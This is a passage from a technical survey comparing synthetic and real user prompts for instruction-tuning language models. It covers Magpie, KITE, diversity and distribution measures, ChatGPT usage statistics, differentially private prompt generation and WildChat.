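| Source of prompts | Answering model | Examples | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 100,000 | 7.2 | 4.0 |
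| Real users (ShareGPT) | ChatGPT | 112,000 | 9.7 | 6.5 |
| Real users (WildChat) | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 652,000 | 14.6 | 8.7 |
| Magpie, 8B generator | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 300,000 | 22.7 | 14.9 |
| The same prompts | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 300,000 | 15.0 | 13.7 |
| Magpie, 70B generator | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 300,000 | 25.1 | 18.9 |

The datasets' answers come from different models, and the fifth row shows how much that matters. Xu and colleagues describe Qwen2-7B-Instruct as comparable to Llama-3-8B-Instruct or slightly weaker. When Qwen answered the same Magpie prompts, the AlpacaEval score fell by a third, which removed almost all of Magpie's lead over WildChat's real prompts. Xu and colleagues nonetheless call the drop slight and conclude that the method depends little on the answering model. On Arena-Hard, Magpie stays five points ahead of WildChat even with Qwen's answers. That lead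 may come from better prompts or from WildChat's older answers. The comparison lacks a test of WildChat's prompts with answers from the same Llama, which would help separate these explanations.

Feuer and Hegde later ran a similar comparison. Models trained on WildChat's prompts, with answers from a tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama or Qwen2 7B, scored within 2.3 points on AlpacaEval of Magpie's models with the corresponding answering model. The base models and training sets differ, so these small gaps mean little. But in both studies, changing the answering model changed the score by more than 2.3 points.

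Magpie's lead also disappears on academic benchmarks. The model trained on the 8B generator's data and the one trained on WildChat both averaged 62.3 across seven of them. Magpie rarely produces maths problems unless steered toward them. Adding 150,000 generated maths, coding and reasoning examples to the 70B generator's data raised the grade-school maths score from 47.9 to 63.1.

The comparison with Self-Instruct is fairer because the same Llama model generated both datasets. With 100,000 training examples each, the model trained on Magpie data scored 20.2 on AlpacaEval, and the one trained on Self-Instruct data scored 7.2. Differences in the prompts may not explain the whole gap, because Self-Instruct's original procedure encourages short answers.

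### Using generated prompts as seeds for later rounds

It is tempting to use the best generated prompts as seeds and start again. Rare requests are the first to disappear. Suppose that one request in 1,000 concerns beekeeping, and a round consists of 500 prompts. The chance that none of them mentions it is

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61.

If the next round starts only from those 500 prompts, beekeeping will probably stay missing unless the generator happens to reintroduce it. Training the generator on its own output makes rare topics even more likely to disappear, because common requests become more probable.

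Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, analyze the damage in a simplified linear model. The expected extra error is

σ² / (T − d − 1) × tr(Σ⋆ Σₜ⁻¹),

where σ² is the noise in the answers, T the number of training examples and d the number of features. Σ⋆ and Σₜ describe how much the real and the training data vary. In the simplest case, each feature contributes its real variance divided by its variance in training. If generated data have only a quarter of the real variance along one feature, that feature's contribution to the error is four times as large.

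Their experiments used five tuned models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, the researchers used each method to add 500 generated questions to a fixed set of human-written ones, then retrained the original model on all the questions collected so far. GPT-5-mini checked the answers for every method. The table shows Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average accuracy on four maths and science tests.

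| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 43.5 |
| Human-written questions only | 44.6 |
| With Self-Instruct questions added | 43.9 |
| With questions aimed at weak skills added | 44.6 |
| With generated text edited token by token | 44.6 |
| With KITE questions added | 45.2 |

Adding Self-Instruct questions to the human-written ones lowered the average for all five models, by less than one point each. Keeping the human-written data in every round prevented a severe collapse.

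Luo and colleagues also used each model's pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate which skills it had mastered. After training on accumulated synthetic data, Llama improved at problems about money, which it already handled well, and got worse at algebra and scheduling, where it was weak. They call this a polarization of competence. These results show how a narrow training set affected accuracy and skill, but they don't directly measure how varied its prompts were.

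To remedy this, KITE first identifies the model's weak skills and requests questions about them. As the model writes, KITE multiplies each token's probability by the token's rank raised to the power 0.75, so the tenth most likely token gets about 5.6 times its usual weight before rescaling. KITE then keeps questions to which the model gives several plausible but different answers, and drops those where the model is most or least uncertain.

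Targeting weak skills mattered most. Without it, accuracy fell to 43.2, slightly below that of the untrained starting point, while removing the rank adjustment lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. Raising the temperature, the obvious way to get more variety, changed the questions superficially but didn't reliably make them more useful. In a separate test on encyclopedia text, repeated training on high-temperature output made a model steadily worse at predicting human writing, whereas its performance stayed stable with KITE.

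With KITE, a 3-billion-parameter Llama kept improving for nine rounds, by less each time. Applying the method to a general assistant would be harder, because finding weak skills requires answers that someone can mark right or wrong.

### Mixing several generators

If each model tends to reuse certain tasks and phrases, combining the output of several models should reduce repetition. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested this for responses. They took the human-written prompts from Dolly, a public instruction dataset, generated responses with either one Llama model or four models from different families, and then tuned Llama 3.1 on each set.

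Their main measure was perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. The original 8-billion-parameter Llama had an average perplexity of 1.26 on the output of the version tuned on one model's answers, 1.38 when the answers came from four models, and 2.68 when they came from humans. Mixing models' answers therefore made the output less predictable, but closed only a small part of the gap with human data. The versions tuned on mixed answers also predicted human-written text better than those tuned on a single model's answers.

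The single source was always a Llama, like the model being tuned, while three of the four mixed sources came from other families. The benefit may therefore come from using other families' text rather than from using several sources. Schaffelder and Gatt did not test a single source from another family. They also did not have the models write prompts, so their result only indirectly supports mixing prompt generators. More varied answers aren't necessarily better, and Feuer and Hegde had found no overall benefit from combining two answering models.

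### Choosing a method

The best choice depends mostly on what a builder already has.

| Material available | Method | Where the variety comes from | Users' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few thousand real prompts | CoT-Self-Instruct | Real prompts | Yes, as seeds |
| Some real prompts and many documents | SynthQuestions | Documents and real prompts | Yes, as examples |
| Human text that could serve as answers | Backtranslation | The text's authors | Not needed |
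| A list of the people likely to ask | Personas | The list | Only if it comes from user records |
| Instructions that are too easy | Evol-Instruct | The instructions and the generator | Only if the instructions contain it |
| An open-weight tuned model and nothing else | Magpie | The model's own training | Unknown |

A builder with even a few thousand real prompts should start from them, because they are the only material in the table that reflects what users ask. Documents are the better starting point for a specialized assistant that has no users yet. If the documents are manuals or articles that already answer questions, backtranslation avoids having a model write the answers. If they are reference material that a user would consult, the SynthQuestions approach fits better.

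Magpie is the cheapest way to get a broad set of ordinary requests, but it needs control over the model's raw input text, which many hosted services don't allow. Evol-Instruct works best on a set that already covers the right subjects. Whichever method they use, builders should draw each round's seeds from the original human material and add generated prompts to that material instead of replacing it.

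## Checking a generated set against what users ask

A varied set of generated prompts may not resemble what users ask. Checking this requires separate tests of diversity (how much the prompts differ from one another), coverage (whether the set includes the kinds of request users make) and proportion (whether each kind is about as common as it is among users). Most published measures test only diversity.

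Suppose a chatbot's users send four kinds of request, and a builder generates three sets of 100 prompts.

| Kind of request | Users | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with writing | 40% | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| Practical advice | 30% | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Facts | 20% | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Coding | 10% | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Different subjects | – | 100 | 100 | 4 |

Every prompt in Set A has its own subject, so the set would score well on a diversity test, but it covers only 30% of what users ask. Set B covers everything users ask, but it has four times as much coding as it should and only a quarter as much writing. Set C has the right mix, but its 40 writing prompts are all rewordings of one request for a birthday message, and its other prompts are just as repetitive.

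### Measures of diversity

Self-Instruct used ROUGE-L to compare each generated instruction with the most similar of its 175 seeds. Wang and colleagues found that a decent number had little overlap, so GPT-3 wasn't just copying the seeds. To test coverage, a builder can instead look for the generated instruction closest to each real prompt. Real prompts with no close match point to gaps in the generated set. Embeddings suit this test better than ROUGE-L, which compares only wording.

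Counting verb-object pairs works poorly on what users type. Self-Instruct's parser found no such pair in many questions, such as "Which of these statements are true?", and a prompt like "Timetable?" has no verb at all.

Average embedding distance takes meaning into account but can hide repetition. Suppose half the prompts in a set are the same request for a recipe, the other half are the same request for a Python script, and the distance between the two requests is 1. The average distance over all pairs is then about 0.5, the same as in a set with no repeats where every prompt is 0.5 away from every other.

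Average distance can miss clusters in real data too. *Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) compared conversations that Gemini had invented with posts from the forum 4chan that Gemini had rewritten to remove abuse. The average distances were close, at 0.99 for the invented conversations and 1.1 for the rewritten posts, but a map of the embeddings showed the invented conversations packed into several dense clusters. They also shared about three times as many two-word sequences with one another as the posts did. Forum posts aren't prompts, so the experiment is better evidence about the measures than about users. The Vendi score, which Zhu and colleagues used for SynthQuestions, handles clusters better because it increases with the number of distinct groups in a set, but it can't show whether they are the groups users need.

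Vocabulary measures are the least informative about requests. One of them, MTLD, is roughly the average number of words in a text before repetition lowers the share of distinct words below a fixed level. Zhu and colleagues calculated it for 10,000 samples from each of 15 datasets, including the ones discussed here.

| Dataset | Source of prompts | MTLD |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Real users | 86.6 |
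| SynthQuestions | Language model | 77.2 |
| Alpaca | Language model | 64.1 |
| Evol-Instruct | Language model | 60.2 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Real users | 59.9 |
| ShareGPT | Real users | 59.9 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users | 58.4 |

WildChat has the highest score of the 15 datasets, but three other collections of real prompts score lower than Alpaca, which is synthetic. The seven human datasets average 70 and the eight synthetic ones 64, though the two groups' scores overlap a lot. Zhu and colleagues don't specify whether the samples include the answers. Chatbots wrote the answers even in the human datasets, so if they were included, some of the low scores may reflect the chatbots' vocabulary.

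All these measures reduce a dataset to one number or one picture. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026) instead compares synthetic and human data example by example, according to how confidently and consistently a small model learns each one. The method requires a known correct answer for each example, so it suits classification and grammar tasks better than open-ended requests.

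### Comparing category frequencies

Testing coverage and proportion requires sorting both sets into the same categories. Jensen–Shannon divergence then summarizes how far apart the two lists of shares are. If category i has share pᵢ among users and qᵢ in the generated set, and mᵢ is the average of the two, then

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ).

If a category's share in one list is zero, it adds nothing to that list's sum. The result is 0 bits if the lists are identical and 1 bit if they have no category in common.

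For the users and Set B above, the averages are 0.25, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.25. The first sum is

0.4 log₂(0.4/0.25) + 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.20) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.30) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.25) ≈ 0.198.

The second sum, with Set B's shares in place of the users', is about 0.205, so the divergence is about 0.20 bits. Set A, which lacks two categories, scores 0.50. The divergence increases with both missing categories and wrong proportions, but it doesn't distinguish between them. It also doesn't measure anything within a category, so Set C scores 0 despite its repetition.

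The comparison also depends on who defined the categories. Classification tasks make up 22% of Self-Instruct's instructions but only 3.5% of the prompts from OpenAI's customers. Self-Instruct counted any task with a small set of possible answers as classification, whereas the labelers who worked for Ouyang and colleagues could have put a yes-or-no question about a passage under closed question answering. Self-Instruct probably has too much classification, but to measure the excess, one person or model would have to label both sets by the same rules.

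*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) shows how to make this comparison. It covers conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. GPT-5-mini labeled them using OpenAI's published definitions and classification prompt, so the results can be compared with OpenAI's own figures. However, to save money, the study assigned topics to whole conversations, whereas OpenAI labels single messages. A coding session of 20 messages therefore counts once in the study but may count 20 times in OpenAI's figures.

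### Synthetic and real questions from students

Kucia's study of a university faculty's search system used the same categories for student and synthetic questions. Two annotators derived the categories from the 322 student questions and fixed them before labeling the 1,851 synthetic ones, which a Google tool had written from the faculty's web pages and documents. The divergence was 0.203 bits, almost the same as for Set B.

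| | Synthetic | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Questions about class schedules | 8.3% | 27.0% |
| Questions about the academic calendar | 0% | 7.5% |
| Questions about internships | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| Pages or documents that hold the answers | 165 | 53 |
| Share of questions on the top three | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| No single source holds the answer | 0% | 49% |

The different sizes of the two sets don't explain the gap in categories. When Kucia drew random samples of 165 synthetic questions, their average divergence from the full synthetic set was only 0.016 bits. But size does affect the number of sources. The students' 53 sources come from the 165 questions that had a single source, and the synthetic set kept adding new sources as it grew. The shares of the top three sources are a fairer comparison, and they still differ by a factor of three.

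The last row may matter most to someone building a training set. Almost half of the students' questions needed live data or personal details, or were too vague to match to one source. A generator that writes questions from documents produces only questions those documents answer, so its questions give a model no training in asking for details or saying that it doesn't know.

Kucia also tested three search setups, counting how often the right source appeared in the top five results. Dense search compares embeddings, and hybrid search also matches keywords.

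| Method | Synthetic | Students | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense search, ChromaDB | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 |
| Dense search, Qdrant | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 |
| Hybrid search, Qdrant | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 |
| Always returning the five most requested sources | 23.3% | 54.5% | – |

Hybrid search is the best choice on the synthetic questions, but on the students' questions it has no advantage and takes eight times as long as the fastest setup. The difference between 54.5% and 52.7% is only three questions out of 165, so a tie is a safer reading than Kucia's description of the ranking as inverted. More worryingly, the last row shows that a system that always returned the same five pages, whatever the question, would have done as well for the students as any of the search methods.

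The students may have written less in a survey than they would to an assistant, and the 322 questions came from only 89 people. The synthetic questions came from the tool's default settings, and a builder could have asked for shorter ones.

### When people write prompts for researchers

Prompts that people are paid to write aren't necessarily realistic. *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues, 2026) compared synthetic searches for a British used-car site with searches by annotators and by the site's users.

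| Source | Average length | Two words or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 17.6 words | 0.9% |
| Annotators | 14.3 words | 0.4% |
| The site's users | 4.8 words | 47.3% |

The annotators' searches were much closer in length to the models' than to the users'. A typical user typed "BMW 330i" or "electric corsa". Most annotators worked from a card describing an imaginary buyer, and their searches averaged 15.0 words. Annotators who first wrote a search freely and then set the site's filters to match averaged 9.5 words.

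The choice of human reference also changed which synthetic data looked most realistic. Ventirozos and colleagues generated searches with nine styles of prompt and ranked the styles by how close their output came to each reference. The ranking based on free-form searches was almost the same as the one based on real traffic (a rank correlation of 0.94), while the ranking based on scenario cards was much less similar (0.50).

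The same study shows that mistakes can raise a diversity score. Prompts that asked for varied grammar, such as fragments or commands, produced the most varied searches and the ones closest to real traffic. A panel of three language models reviewed the searches that every trained model had misread. It judged 38% to 42% of those from the varied-grammar prompts to be unfaithful to the intended search, compared with 28% of those from prompts that varied only the buyer's personality. The most common fault was a missing condition, such as a price limit written without the word "under". Builders who ask for more variety should check that the generated requests still match their answers.

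### Real users who resemble one another

Real users can be less varied than invented ones. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) used a language model to list facts and preferences about each user from their conversations, then measured the average embedding distance between users.

| Source of conversations | Average distance |
|---|---|
| CUPID, synthetic | 0.649 |
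| WildChat, users sampled at random | 0.656 |
| PrefEval, synthetic | 0.689 |
| PersonaLens, synthetic | 0.706 |
| WildChat, 5,000 selected users | 0.737 |

Many WildChat users talked only about coding, and many used the chatbot too little to reveal much. The selected users rank highest, but Zhang and colleagues chose them partly for diversity and did not filter the synthetic sets the same way. Selecting for diversity also distorts the proportions of actual traffic, because it removes the many similar coders who account for much of it.

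The real conversations were harder to process, however. Annotators judged an additional 22% of the facts extracted from them to be doubtful or wrong. In just over half of the doubtful cases, the model had generalized too far, such as by inferring from one translation request that someone was learning French. In others, it had treated the content of a task as a fact about the user, such as the work experience in a fictional cover letter. The annotators agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.31), so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Still, a generated set can match real prompts on average distance but lack the ambiguity that makes them difficult.

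### What people ask chatbots now

*OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) uses a million ChatGPT messages a month to give much newer figures than those for OpenAI's early customers. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports how ChatGPT requests have changed.

| Topic | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
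| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |

In *ChatGPT Data*, Southern (2026) reports that about one message in five seeks information, roughly the same share as writing. The share of work-related messages fell from 51.6% to 32.2%. If all the topics missing from the table are counted as a fifth group, the divergence between the topic mixes of July 2024 and September 2026 is about 0.05 bits. A generated set that matched users perfectly in July 2024 and was left unchanged would differ from them by that amount in September 2026.

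According to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), the sample excludes business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, so it probably underrepresents business and technical uses. Some of the decline in programming may be due to programmers moving to Codex. The sample also excludes minors and people who don't let OpenAI train on their data.

The mix of requests also varies by user, country and product. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to want a task done, rather than a question answered, when they use ChatGPT for work. Requests involving images and other media made up more than a tenth of messages in Brazil and Colombia, compared with 7.8% worldwide. Anthropic found over 3,000 different work tasks on Claude.ai, but the ten most common, mostly coding, accounted for 24% of conversations. Its next report, *Economic Index March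 2026 report* (2026), found that uses had become more varied.

Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, an independent source, covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that US adults shared between July 2025 and June 2026. Health was the largest of 28 subjects, at 10.2% of conversations, but the share was 22% when a classifier checked every conversation for health content and counted emotional support. Questions about schoolwork fell by half over the winter break, so a builder who collected prompts only in December would underestimate how often students ask for help.

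### Checking with a few hundred real prompts

A builder with about 300 real prompts can test all three properties in a few days.

1. Divide the prompts by user before generating anything. Use one part as seeds if needed and keep the rest for checking. A generated set will naturally resemble its own seeds.
2. Sort the real prompts into 10 to 20 categories and fix the definitions. Then mix the checking prompts with an equal number of generated ones and label them all without knowing which are which. If a model does the labeling, check 50 of its labels by hand.
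3. For coverage, list the categories that the generated set lacks. Then find the nearest generated prompt to each real one by embedding distance, and read the 30 worst matches.
4. For proportion, label a few thousand generated prompts and calculate the divergence between their shares and the real ones. Repeat the calculation with random samples of the generated set, each as large as the real one, in place of the real prompts. Those results show how much divergence chance alone produces.
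5. For diversity, compare real and generated prompts within each category, using samples of equal size.
6. Read 50 prompts of each kind side by side for length, missing details and requests that nobody could answer as written.

A check against 300 user prompts has about a 5% chance of missing a kind of request that makes up 1% of traffic (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and it can easily miss rarer ones. For a category with a 10% share, the margin of error is about 3.4 points. Kucia recommends collecting 50 to 100 real questions before launching a search system. That is enough to show that users write short questions, but even 100 prompts will reliably include only the kinds of request that make up at least 3% of traffic.

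The repair depends on which test failed. Dropping surplus prompts can correct the proportions, but it would shrink Set B from 100 prompts to 25, because its 10 writing prompts would have to make up 40% of the total. Generating more writing prompts usually wastes less. Missing categories always require new prompts, preferably with material from the missing subject. A builder may also keep extra examples of difficult requests, as long as the choice is deliberate.

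### Checking without real prompts

Someone with no prompts can often get a few dozen within a week by surveying the intended users, as Kucia did. Asking people what they recently needed and letting them type it into a plain box is better than giving them a scenario, since the scenario cards in the car study led to longer and less realistic searches.

Published data can then supply the proportions. For a general assistant, the builder can label the generated prompts with OpenAI's classification instructions and compare each category's share with the latest month of Signals data, which OpenAI licenses for free reuse with attribution. If the assistant handles only text, the builder should remove the media requests and rescale the rest, which raises the share for writing from 21.4% to about 23.5%. For an assistant meant for work, OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) has finer categories,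 covering 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries.

These tables contain no prompts, so checking length and wording requires a public collection such as WildChat. *ShareChat* (2025) is another option, with public conversations from five chatbots sorted into seven topics. It is heavily weighted toward ChatGPT, with one analysis covering 101,989 ChatGPT conversations and only 946 from Claude. People may also share conversations they found impressive or funny more often than routine ones.

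No public collection of prompts matches what a new product's users will ask, so it makes sense to compare the generated set with at least two. If a category is scarcer in the generated set than in each of them, the builder should add to it. If the collections disagree on a category's share, the builder can't reasonably set a target more precise than the difference between them. After launch, the builder should replace these collections with the first few hundred prompts from consenting users.

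## Training on real and on synthetic prompts: the direct comparisons

How closely generated prompts resemble real ones does not determine how well they train a model. Testing that requires training on both, and few researchers have done so without also changing the answers. In three of the better-controlled comparisons, real prompts did clearly better once and slightly better once, and generated prompts did better once.

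### What a fair test requires

A fair test changes only the prompts. The model trained on real prompts and the one trained on synthetic prompts should start from the same base model and train in the same way on the same number of examples. A single model should write the responses to both sets of prompts. The test prompts should come from real users and appear in neither training set.

Comparisons also have to use the same version of the answering model. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) collected answers from two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct to the same 250,333 real prompts. Students learned notably more from the finished version than from the one that had only had supervised training.

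The real and generated prompts should also be filtered in the same way. If researchers keep the best tenth of the real prompts and all of the generated ones, they are partly measuring the effect of the filter. Scores also vary by chance, as Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) found in *Tülu 3* when they trained models on the same data with different random seeds. Five 8-billion-parameter models averaged between 59.8 and 60.1 across the project's benchmarks, but three 70-billion-parameter models ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. At the larger size, a two-point gap between two single runs could be due to chance.

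Of the four studies below, only *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (Yu, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) meets every condition, including testing on unseen real prompts. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Ma, Mizuki and colleagues, 2025) matched everything else but used a standard benchmark. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a family of fully open models, and *Tülu 3* report the effects of adding or removing whole datasets.

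| Study | Same base model | Same answering model | Same number of examples | Same training | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu, Kairouz and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 800 unseen real prompts |
| Ma and colleagues, two matched pairs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | MT-Bench |
| Lambert and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes | Standard benchmarks |
| *Olmo 3* | Yes | No | Roughly | Yes | Standard benchmarks |

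### Synthetic prompts with a privacy guarantee

Yu, Kairouz and colleagues wanted to protect users' privacy. People paid to answer or rank users' prompts read whatever the users typed, and a model trained on the prompts may later repeat it. The researchers examined 12,472 Chatbot Arena prompts from a dataset whose publishers had already tried to remove personal information. GPT-3.5 flagged more than 6,000 possibly sensitive details, such as names, places and employers, in over a fifth of the prompts. In manual checks, 21% to 41% of the flagged details were sensitive, depending on the type of detail.

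Their remedy is to train a generator on the real prompts under differential privacy, and to use only the generator's prompts from then on. Differential privacy limits how much any one prompt can affect the result. Take a randomized training procedure M and two datasets, D and D′, that differ by a single prompt. For every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

ε limits how much anyone can infer from the trained model about whether a particular prompt was in the data, and a smaller ε means a stricter limit. δ allows a small excess over that limit. In the main experiment ε was 5.98 and δ was 5 × 10⁻⁷. Since e^5.98 is about 395, including one prompt could in theory make some result almost 400 times as likely, which is a loose worst-case guarantee. With the stricter setting of 2.91, the factor is about 18. The guarantee applies to each prompt separately, so it protects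 someone who typed the same address into 20 prompts much less, because ε grows in proportion to the number of repetitions.

In the first of the method's two stages, the researchers tuned LLaMA 13B on 180,000 real prompts. At each training step, they capped the size of the update that any one prompt could cause and added random noise to the total. The tuned model then wrote a million prompts.

The noise distorts the mix of requests, so the second stage corrects the proportions. A program sorts the million generated prompts into 1,000 clusters by their embeddings. It counts the real prompts nearest to each cluster, adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each count, and draws generated prompts from the clusters in proportion to these noisy counts. For example, if 900 real prompts are nearest to a cluster of Python questions and the noise raises that count to 908, the program draws 908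 prompts from the cluster for a final set of 180,000. The counts average 180, so the noise does little harm, and the whole stage raises ε only from 5.94 to 5.98. Later uses of the finished prompts don't weaken the privacy guarantee any further.

GPT-3.5 Turbo answered every set of prompts, and the researchers trained a LLaMA 7B model on each set. The models then answered 800 unseen Chatbot Arena prompts, and GPT-4 compared their answers with those of a model trained on FLAN's research tasks. The AlpacaEval column shows win rates against text-davinci-003.

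| Training prompts | Unseen real prompts | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN research tasks | 50% (baseline) | 63.9% |
| Real prompts | 68.9% | 74.2% |
| Real prompts, with private training on prompts and answers | 60.7% | 64.9% |
| Synthetic, ε = 5.94, proportions not corrected | 62.7% | 70.2% |
| Synthetic, ε = 2.91, corrected | 65.6% | – |
| Synthetic, ε = 5.98, corrected | 67.8% | 71.6% |
| The same, with 300,000 prompts | 68.1% | 71.2% |

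With equal numbers of prompts, the synthetic set scored 1.1 points below the real one. The choice of test prompts alone gives each win rate a margin of error of about 3 points, so that gap could be due to chance. But the synthetic set also trailed by 2.6 points on AlpacaEval, and the model trained on it won 48.0% of direct comparisons with the model trained on real prompts. Real prompts were probably slightly better. Correcting the proportions recovered about five of the six points that the uncorrected synthetic set had lost, so they are worth checking in any synthetic set.

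In OpenAI's comparison of InstructGPT with FLAN, the training sets differed in their answers as well as their prompts. Here GPT-3.5 Turbo answered both sets of prompts, and the model trained on real prompts still won 68.9% of the time. It had an advantage because the test prompts came from the same website as its training prompts, but it also led by ten points on AlpacaEval, so prompts alone can make a large difference.

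Yu, Kairouz and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, the stage where OpenAI used most of its customers' prompts. They trained Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, using an existing reward model. Rewards and win rates were nearly the same throughout training with real prompts as with private synthetic ones, while FLAN's prompts gave worse results. These findings are encouraging, but the evidence is limited because it comes from one small model.

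In a separate test of leakage, the researchers planted fake phone numbers and addresses in the generator's training data. The version without privacy protection reproduced those that had appeared 10 or 100 times, while the versions with privacy protection reproduced none.

The method replaces users' prompts with synthetic ones, but it still needs real prompts to do so. The generator was trained on 180,000 of them, and the second stage matched their proportions. A company can use the method to avoid showing its customers' prompts to annotators, but one without customers has nothing to train the generator on. These results don't show that prompts invented from scratch would do as well.

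### Real prompts against Magpie's

Ma and colleagues compared real prompts with synthetic ones from Magpie, in which a tuned model writes the user's turn with no real prompts to imitate directly. The real prompts were the opening messages of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations collected through Chatbot Arena. Removing toxic conversations and duplicates left 453,889. Within each of two pairs of datasets, the answering model and the number of examples were the same. The scores are for Llama 3.1 8B on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10.

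| Answering model | Examples | Real prompts | Magpie prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49,052 | 6.20 | 5.61 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 200,000 | 6.50 | 5.82 |

Real prompts gave better results in both comparisons. The first is less fair to the synthetic prompts, because the researchers shrank the real set to match by keeping only the roughly one-ninth of examples with the highest quality scores. The second is more convincing because Magpie's developers had also filtered their set, and selection seems to have mattered little, since training on all 453,671 real prompts with Gemma's answers gave a score of 6.40.

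The answers mattered more than the prompts. Replacing the chatbots' original 2023 answers to the LMSYS prompts with new ones from Llama 3.1 405B raised the score from about 4.1 to 6.82. That gain of 2.7 points is more than four times the gain from replacing Magpie's prompts in the first pair.

Results for other base models were mixed, and the answering models differed in these tests. Real prompts with Llama 405B's answers scored higher than Magpie on Gemma 2 9B and much higher on Qwen2.5 7B (7.10 to 5.61), but Magpie scored higher on OLMo 2 13B (6.85 to 6.49). Ma and colleagues note that this Magpie set had conversations of several turns, while theirs had only opening messages, and that their model was ahead on the first turn. The scores with Llama's answers are consistent with this, but with Gemma's answers the real prompts scored lower on the first turn as well.

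### Comparisons that favor synthetic prompts

*CoT-Self-Instruct*, by a different Yu and colleagues, found that training on prompts generated from pairs of real ones gave better results than training on WildChat's prompts when the same model answered both sets. The generator also produced better training data when it reasoned at length before writing each prompt than when it reasoned briefly or used Self-Instruct's format. A result for one method of generating prompts may therefore not hold for another.

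*Winning Big with Small Models* (2025) reports that models trained on synthetic data could answer questions about products more accurately than models trained on crowdsourced data. The human questions were harder for Llama 3 to predict. The researchers suggest that the synthetic answers were easier to learn from because they were more consistent with the retrieved documents. But the two datasets differed in their answers as well as their questions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the prompts. It also does not test customers' prompts, because crowdworkers wrote the human data.

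Real collections also differ greatly from one another, so a comparison with synthetic data can depend on which real collection the researchers used. Zhu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on several datasets. On AlpacaEval, the model scored 14.6 with WildChat and 9.1 with ShareGPT, but only 5.2 with Chatbot Arena's conversations, below the 6.2 it scored with UltraChat, a synthetic set. Different chatbots wrote the original answers in these datasets, which may explain the ranking as well as the prompts do.

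### How WildChat came about

Many of these experiments rely on *WildChat* because it is one of the few large collections that anyone can download. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built it by running two free chatbots from April 2023 to May 2024, one using GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other GPT-4. Users didn't need an account, but they had to accept a data collection and sharing agreement and then confirm a second message. The public version has 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 internet addresses. Software removed names, phone numbers and other personal details, and the researchers released the internet addresses only in scrambled form.

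The average user message in WildChat is 296 tokens, compared with 20 for Alpaca's generated instructions. About 41% of WildChat's conversations have more than one turn, and only 53% of turns are in English. Zhao and colleagues measured coverage by tuning a model on each dataset's opening prompts and testing how well it predicted the others'. The model tuned on WildChat predicted Open Assistant's and ShareGPT's prompts better than any model not trained on those sets, and it came close to the best score on Alpaca's.

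WildChat's free, anonymous access attracts particular uses. At least one of two classifiers flagged 10.5% of user turns as toxic, and most of those flagged by OpenAI's classifier were sexual. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, 62% of English opening prompts asked for help with creative or other writing. Olmo 3's developers sorted WildChat by topic and removed or reduced requests for images and basic greetings, which they say improved the model's behavior. Developers of a narrower product would have to remove much more.

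To see whether the data could train a chatbot, Zhao and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B on the conversations collected by mid-July 2023. The tuned model, WildLlama, scored 6.35 on MT-Bench, ahead of Llama 2 Chat (6.26) and Vicuna (6.13) at the same size. Vicuna was trained on ShareGPT conversations, so comparing it with WildLlama compares two collections of real prompts. The experiment did not include a version trained on synthetic prompts.

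### Removing and adding datasets

Tülu 3 trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama on 939,344 prompts, including 100,000 from WildChat and about 285,000 that models had written from personas. It then repeated the training in separate runs, one without the WildChat prompts and one without the persona prompts.

| Training data | Average of 12 tests | AlpacaEval | Precise instructions (IFEval) | Competition maths (MATH) |
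|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 60.1 | 12.4 | 72.8 | 31.5 |
| Without WildChat | 58.9 | 7.5 | 70.1 | 31.8 |
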